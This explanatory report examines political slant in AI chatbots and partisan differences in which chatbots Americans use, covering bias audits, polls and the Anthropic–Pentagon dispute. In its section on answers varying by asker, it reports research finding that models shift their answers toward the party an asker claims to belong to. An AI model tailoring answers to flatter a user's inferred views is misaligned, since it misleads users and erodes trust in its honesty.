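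Convovo's instructions forbade hedging, and OpenAI objected that the test used a developer interface and not ChatGPT itself. The objection has some merit. The Algorithms+Elections Project collected 576 answers to questions about how to vote from real ChatGPT accounts, and only two recommended a candidate outright. The Convovo test showed a sharp difference between the two models, but few users will see it in that form.

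### Comparing models with real voters

Another approach compares a model's answers with those of Republicans and Democrats instead of asking readers to judge them. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) gave six models 1,540 multiple-choice questions that Pew had asked between 2017 and 2021. For each question, they measured how far the model's answer was from each party's answers.

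Their measure, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest amount of shifting that would turn one set of answers into another. Imagine a question with three options in order: a major problem, a minor problem and not a problem. Suppose Democrats split 70%, 20% and 10% and Republicans 30%, 40% and 30%, while the model always answers "a major problem". To match the model, 20% of Democrats would have to move one step and 10% two steps:

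Distance from Democrats = 0.2 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.4

Distance from Republicans = 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.0

The six models were closer to Democrats than to Republicans on 57% to 63% of all the questions, and on 70% to 77% of the 500 questions that divided the parties most.

The choice of test can change a model's apparent politics. On the Political Compass Test, a quiz of 62 statements, Gemini 2.5 Flash tied for the furthest left of the six models, although readers in 2025 had seen Google's models as the most neutral. A model has to pick one option on a quiz but can explain both sides in prose.

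How slanted a model appears also depends on the comparison group. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) asked 31 models to vote on bills, decide Supreme Court cases and answer a voter survey. On the main party divide in Congress, the models fell between Democrats and Republicans, but compared with ordinary voters, even the most conservative models were only slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat. Moderate overall scores also hid extreme positions on single topics, so two users who ask about different issues could form opposite impressions of the same model.

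### One chatbot, different answers

A model's answers can also depend on who is asking. Törnberg and Schimmel repeated the 500 most divisive questions, adding a sentence in which the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat.

| Stated identity of the asker | Questions on which models were closer to Democrats |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
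| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

All six models moved from the Democratic side to the Republican side when the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican. They moved much less for a progressive Democrat, partly because they had less room to move left.

Törnberg and Schimmel suggest another reason: the models already treat an unidentified asker as someone who wants a left-leaning answer. When prompted to describe the asker, the models usually described a researcher, pollster or academic. On the most divisive questions, 75% of the responses indicated that the asker wanted the answer Democrats prefer. Such responses are only indirect evidence of how a model produces its answers. The models may also have treated "as a conservative Republican" partly as an instruction to answer like one.

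The shifts are much smaller in ordinary use. In the real accounts tested by the Algorithms+Elections Project, ChatGPT's memory barely moved answers towards the user's party on average. Real conversations may indicate a user's party less clearly than an explicit statement does, and a long answer can change its emphasis without changing which party it favours. Individual cases varied more. On a scale from −3 (favouring Democrats) to +3 (favouring Republicans), one Michigan Democrat received an answer scored 0 without memory and one scored −3 with memory, which recommended the Democratic candidate.

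If chatbots adapt more to their users, partisans may have less reason to switch brands, since Republicans and Democrats could each get answers they like from the same chatbot. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in 2023 that personalisation was the solution to disagreements over what counts as neutral. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall warned Fox Business that personalisation could create echo chambers.

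## Do Republicans and Democrats choose different chatbots?

Among people who work in politics, Republicans use Grok far more than Democrats do, and Democrats may favour Claude. Evidence about the general public is much more limited. The few published figures show small gaps between the parties, and most surveys about particular chatbots don't include results by party.

### How far apart could the parties be?

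Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) reports that 44% of adults ever use ChatGPT, 24% Gemini, 17% Copilot, 14% Meta AI, 8% Grok and 6% Claude. These totals limit how much the parties can differ, even without a breakdown by party.

Counting leaners, Republicans make up 45% of adults and Democrats 49% in the survey by Gottfried and colleagues. Suppose that every Grok user were a Republican and every Claude user a Democrat. Then:

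Republicans who use Grok = 8% / 0.45 ≈ 18%

Democrats who use Claude = 6% / 0.49 ≈ 12%

The largest possible party gap in ChatGPT use is small for the opposite reason. Nearly all chatbot users use ChatGPT. Since 49% of adults use some chatbot and 44% use ChatGPT, only about 5% use chatbots but not ChatGPT. If all of those people were Republicans, they would make up 11% of Republicans, and ChatGPT use would be about 38% among Republicans and 50% among Democrats, a gap of 12 points.

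The same reasoning gives a ceiling for each brand:

| Chatbot | Largest possible Republican lead | Largest possible Democratic lead |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 9 points | 12 points |
| Gemini | 49 points | 49 points |
| Copilot | 38 points | 35 points |
| Meta AI | 31 points | 29 points |
| Grok | 18 points | 16 points |
| Claude | 13 points | 12 points |

In February 2026, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude could not have had a partisan gap as large as the 28 points in CNN's regular audience, let alone the 39 points in Fox News's. Gemini, Copilot and Meta AI had enough users for a gap as large as CNN's to be possible, but many people come across those three without choosing them. In a March survey of 2,021 adults, Ipsos (2026) found that 47% of Gemini's weekly users had seen its summaries above ordinary Google results, while 39% had gone to Gemini and typed a question. Most Copilot users had encountered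 it inside Microsoft products such as Word, and most Meta AI users inside apps such as WhatsApp and Instagram.

A chatbot with few users can still have a very partisan user base. If 18% of Republicans and no Democrats used Grok, its users would be completely one-sided, but 82% of Republicans would not use it.

The maximum possible shares are even lower for weekly use. Ipsos found that 5% of adults had used Grok in the past week and 3% had used Claude, so at most about 11% of Republicans could have used Grok that week, and at most about 6% of Democrats could have used Claude.

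### What polls of the public show

The best figures by party for individual chatbots come from EMI Research Solutions (2025), a market research firm that surveys several online panels every quarter. At the end of 2025, 56% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats in its sample had used ChatGPT in the past 30 days. The brands ranked in the same order in each political group. EMI's article gives no party figures for Grok or Claude, the two brands most likely to show a split.

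EMI's results depend heavily on which panel the respondents came from. ChatGPT use ranged from 36% in one panel to 71% in another, a spread seven times the gap between the parties. Men in the sample also used ChatGPT much more than women (57% and 44%), whereas Pew found no difference. If Republicans are 14 points more likely than Democrats to be men, as in Gallup's sample of workers, that alone would give Republicans a lead of almost 2 points in ChatGPT use.

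In August 2026, EMI Research Solutions (2026) published the shares of people who were very or extremely familiar with each brand.

| Very or extremely familiar with | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 42% | 43% |
| Gemini | 38% | 37% |
| Copilot | 26% | 25% |
| Claude | 19% | 19% |
| Grok | 18% | 15% |

If one party had taken up Claude or Grok in large numbers, its members would probably be more familiar with it, although people can be familiar with a product without using it, or know it well because they dislike it. Only Grok shows a gap of more than a point between the parties, and sex could account for about half of that gap, because twice as many men as women were familiar with Grok.

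Demographic differences between the parties could also create small gaps in chatbot use. Pew Research Center's *Men are more likely than women to report using Gemini* (2026) shows that 11% of men and 4% of women use Grok. Because men are more likely than women to be Republicans, this would give Republicans a lead of about a point even if politics played no part. Claude's users are unusually well off and well educated. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* reports that 80% live in households that earn more than $100,000 a year. Since Democrats are more likely to have degrees, Claude's users could lean slightly Democratic for that reason alone.

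### People who work in politics

Two surveys of political professionals break down results for individual chatbots by party. The AAPC surveyed consultants in March 2026. In May, four newsletter writers and consultants, including Katie Harbath of the newsletter Anchor Change, surveyed 68 campaign professionals online. The percentages in the May survey are consistent with a sample of about 28 Democrats and 31 Republicans.

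The table gives the share who use each chatbot, and the gap with its approximate margin of error.

| Chatbot | Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok | Consultants, March | 5% | 25% | Republicans +20 (±10) |
| | Campaign staff, May | 4% | 45% | Republicans +41 (±19) |
| Claude | Consultants, March | 45% | 34% | Democrats +11 (±14) |
| | Campaign staff, May | 82% | 58% | Democrats +24 (±22) |
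| ChatGPT | Consultants, March | 77% | 67% | Democrats +10 (±13) |
| | Campaign staff, May | 43% | 74% | Republicans +31 (±24) |

The party gap is clearest for Grok, where it is about twice the margin of error in both surveys. In Harbath's survey, 14 of the 18 Grok users were Republicans and one was a Democrat. Both surveys also found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to use Claude, but the gap among consultants could be chance, and the gap among campaign staff only just exceeds the margin of error.

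ChatGPT use was 10 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans in the March survey but 31 points lower in the May survey. Sampling error alone is unlikely to explain so large a difference. The May survey also found Claude use 24 points higher among Republicans, which suggests that the two surveys reached different kinds of people. Democrats may have left ChatGPT for Claude between the surveys, after a boycott that began at the end of February, but that would not explain why Republicans used Claude more.

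The margins are probably too small to support a conclusion in any case, because both surveys relied on people who chose to respond. Colleagues may also use the same chatbot because their firm bought it. A third of the consultants said their firm pays for enterprise or custom AI tools.

People may also choose different chatbots because they do different work. Anchor Change's *The partisan divide in campaign AI use* reports that 61% of the Republican consultants and 25% of the Democratic consultants used AI to generate images, video or audio, while the Democrats were somewhat more likely to use it for research. Copilot was used by 33% of the Republicans and 16% of the Democrats, a gap nearly as wide as Grok's, although Copilot has no obvious political following.

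Campaigns & Elections' *A New Survey Reveals How Campaign Pros Are Actually Using AI* describes Claude as the Democrats' "model of choice" and ChatGPT as the Republicans' most used tool. But the percentages in Harbath's survey add up to well over 100, so many people use several chatbots. More than half of the Republicans use Claude, and more than two in five of the Democrats use ChatGPT. Even these professionals, who make their living from party politics, often use the same chatbots as the other side, whereas many regular Fox News viewers would never watch CNN.

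Harbath told the magazine that Anthropic's clash with the Pentagon, the US defence department, might be one reason for the split.

### The Pentagon dispute and the ChatGPT boycott

The clearest occasion so far for Americans to switch chatbots over politics was a dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. In late February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic a deadline to grant the military broader access to Claude or lose a $200 million contract. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on using Claude for fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance of Americans.

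On Friday 27 February, Trump called Anthropic a "Radical Left AI company", and the administration ordered government agencies to stop using Claude. The Pentagon also moved to label the company a supply chain risk, which could cost it business with other military contractors. Hours later, OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal. Axios' *Claude dethrones ChatGPT as top U.S. app after Pentagon saga* describes the limits in that deal as similar to Anthropic's.

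Calls to delete ChatGPT spread on social media that weekend. An Instagram account called "quitGPT" gained about 10,000 followers, and a Reddit post on the subject got 30,000 upvotes. Some people gave openly partisan reasons, pointing to a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a fund supporting Trump. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in *Pentagon dispute bolsters Anthropic reputation but raises questions about AI readiness* that OpenAI's Sam Altman later admitted the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy".

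Claude became the most downloaded iPhone app in the United States on the Saturday. By Monday, according to the research firm Sensor Tower, it led on all phones. Similarweb, another firm, estimated that ChatGPT was still ahead on the Sunday, with about 312,000 US downloads to Claude's 186,000, so the timing depends on which estimate is used. Digiday's *How Anthropic’s Pentagon refusal is paying off* reports these estimates and a 295% rise in ChatGPT uninstalls. It doesn't give the usual number of uninstalls, so the rise could represent a small fraction of ChatGPT's users.

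Claude was also rising in the app rankings before the dispute. It ranked 131st among free iPhone apps on 30 January and spent most of February in the top 20. Some people who installed it that weekend may have wanted to try a product in the news, whatever they thought of the Pentagon.

### Did the parties take sides?

Voters did divide by party over the dispute itself. Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026) surveyed 1,541 registered voters from 8 to 12 March, explaining each side's position before asking for their opinions.

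| | Sided with Anthropic | Sided with Hegseth |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 78% | 4% |
| Independents | 60% | 17% |
| Republicans | 14% | 62% |

The 64-point gap in support for Anthropic is wider than any gap in trust in Fox News or CNN, or in viewing of them, in Pew's survey. But the question named a member of Trump's cabinet, so some voters were probably choosing between the administration and its opponents without a firm view of Anthropic.

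The partisan divide nearly disappears when pollsters ask about the company itself. In the 2026 Axios Harris poll, which scores the reputations of well-known companies, Anthropic's scores among Republicans and Democrats were 1 point apart. Axios' *GOP embraces AI over Dems* reports that Anthropic ranked 15th of 100 companies overall and OpenAI 68th.

The partisan gap in OpenAI's reputation score grew from 1 point in 2024 to 12 points in 2026, with Republicans rating the company higher both times. These are points on a score, so they can't be compared directly with percentage-point gaps in use or trust. The higher Republican rating is surprising because readers in both parties had judged OpenAI's answers to be left-leaning.

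Party gaps also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X, so OpenAI's gap may reflect changing views of the whole industry more than anything about ChatGPT. Laughlin (2026), in *The AI Trust Report*, found a similar pattern in data from the polling firm Morning Consult. Net trust in April 2026, averaged over ten AI brands, was about 18 among Republicans and 7 among Democrats, the widest gap since the series began. Another chart in the report combines March and April and shows a gap of about 8 points instead of 11. An average over brands can't show whether Democrats trust one brand more than another.

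Many adults have no opinion on whether to trust the companies that make chatbots. In March and April, this was true of 80% of adults for xAI, 73% for Anthropic and 44% for OpenAI, even though Anthropic's fight with the government had just been national news. Some of these people may know Claude or Grok without knowing who makes them.

Those who do have opinions don't always follow party lines. In Slingshot Strategies' *Americans on AI, In Their Own Words* (2026), some respondents in both parties praised Anthropic's refusal. Opinions of Grok, by contrast, depended mostly on what people already thought of Musk. Grok therefore has a better-known reason for a partisan following, and it also has the clearest split among professionals.

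### Who switched, and did they stay?

Downloads show that people tried Claude, but surveys are needed to show whether they kept using it. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, asked three separate probability samples which AI services they had used in the past week. The share who named Claude was 3.0% in early March, 4.4% in mid-March and 4.3% in early April.

The rise seems to have lasted at least a few weeks. But only 50 to 90 people in each sample used Claude, and the upward trend would no longer be statistically significant after a correction for testing ten services. The first survey also took place after the weekend of the boycott, so it may have missed the first wave of new users. Epoch AI doesn't attribute the increase to a particular event.

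Pink reports in *How the Consumer AI Landscape Is Shifting* that Claude's active users grew from about 5% to 9% in the four months to spring 2026, according to Morning Consult. The gains came mostly from people with high incomes or advanced degrees. In households earning more than $100,000, use of Claude doubled to 17%, while ChatGPT fell from about 68% to 63% and Grok from about 17% to 11%. This could be because liberal professionals stopped using OpenAI's and Musk's chatbots, or because professionals of any party found Claude better for their work.

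YouGov (2026) asks people which AI tool they most prefer among those they would consider using. Between February and July, ChatGPT fell 5.9 points, but Claude rose only 0.8. Gemini gained 6.8 points and Copilot 3.0, although neither was the alternative recommended in the boycott. These figures would not include people who added Claude as a second chatbot, so the dispute may have increased its use more than the 0.8-point rise indicates.

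These download figures and surveys don't include the party of the people who installed Claude or deleted ChatGPT. They also don't track the same people over time, so they can't show whether the new users stayed. It is reasonable to guess from the opinion polls and the complaints about Brockman's donation that the boycott leaned Democratic, but nobody has measured this.

Even a completely Democratic switch would have had a limited effect on the public as a whole. Epoch AI's figures rose by 1.4% of adults during March. If every additional user were a Democrat, weekly use of Claude among Democrats would have grown by:

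1.4% / 0.49 ≈ 3 points

Morning Consult's larger rise, about 4% of adults over four months, could have added at most about 8 points.
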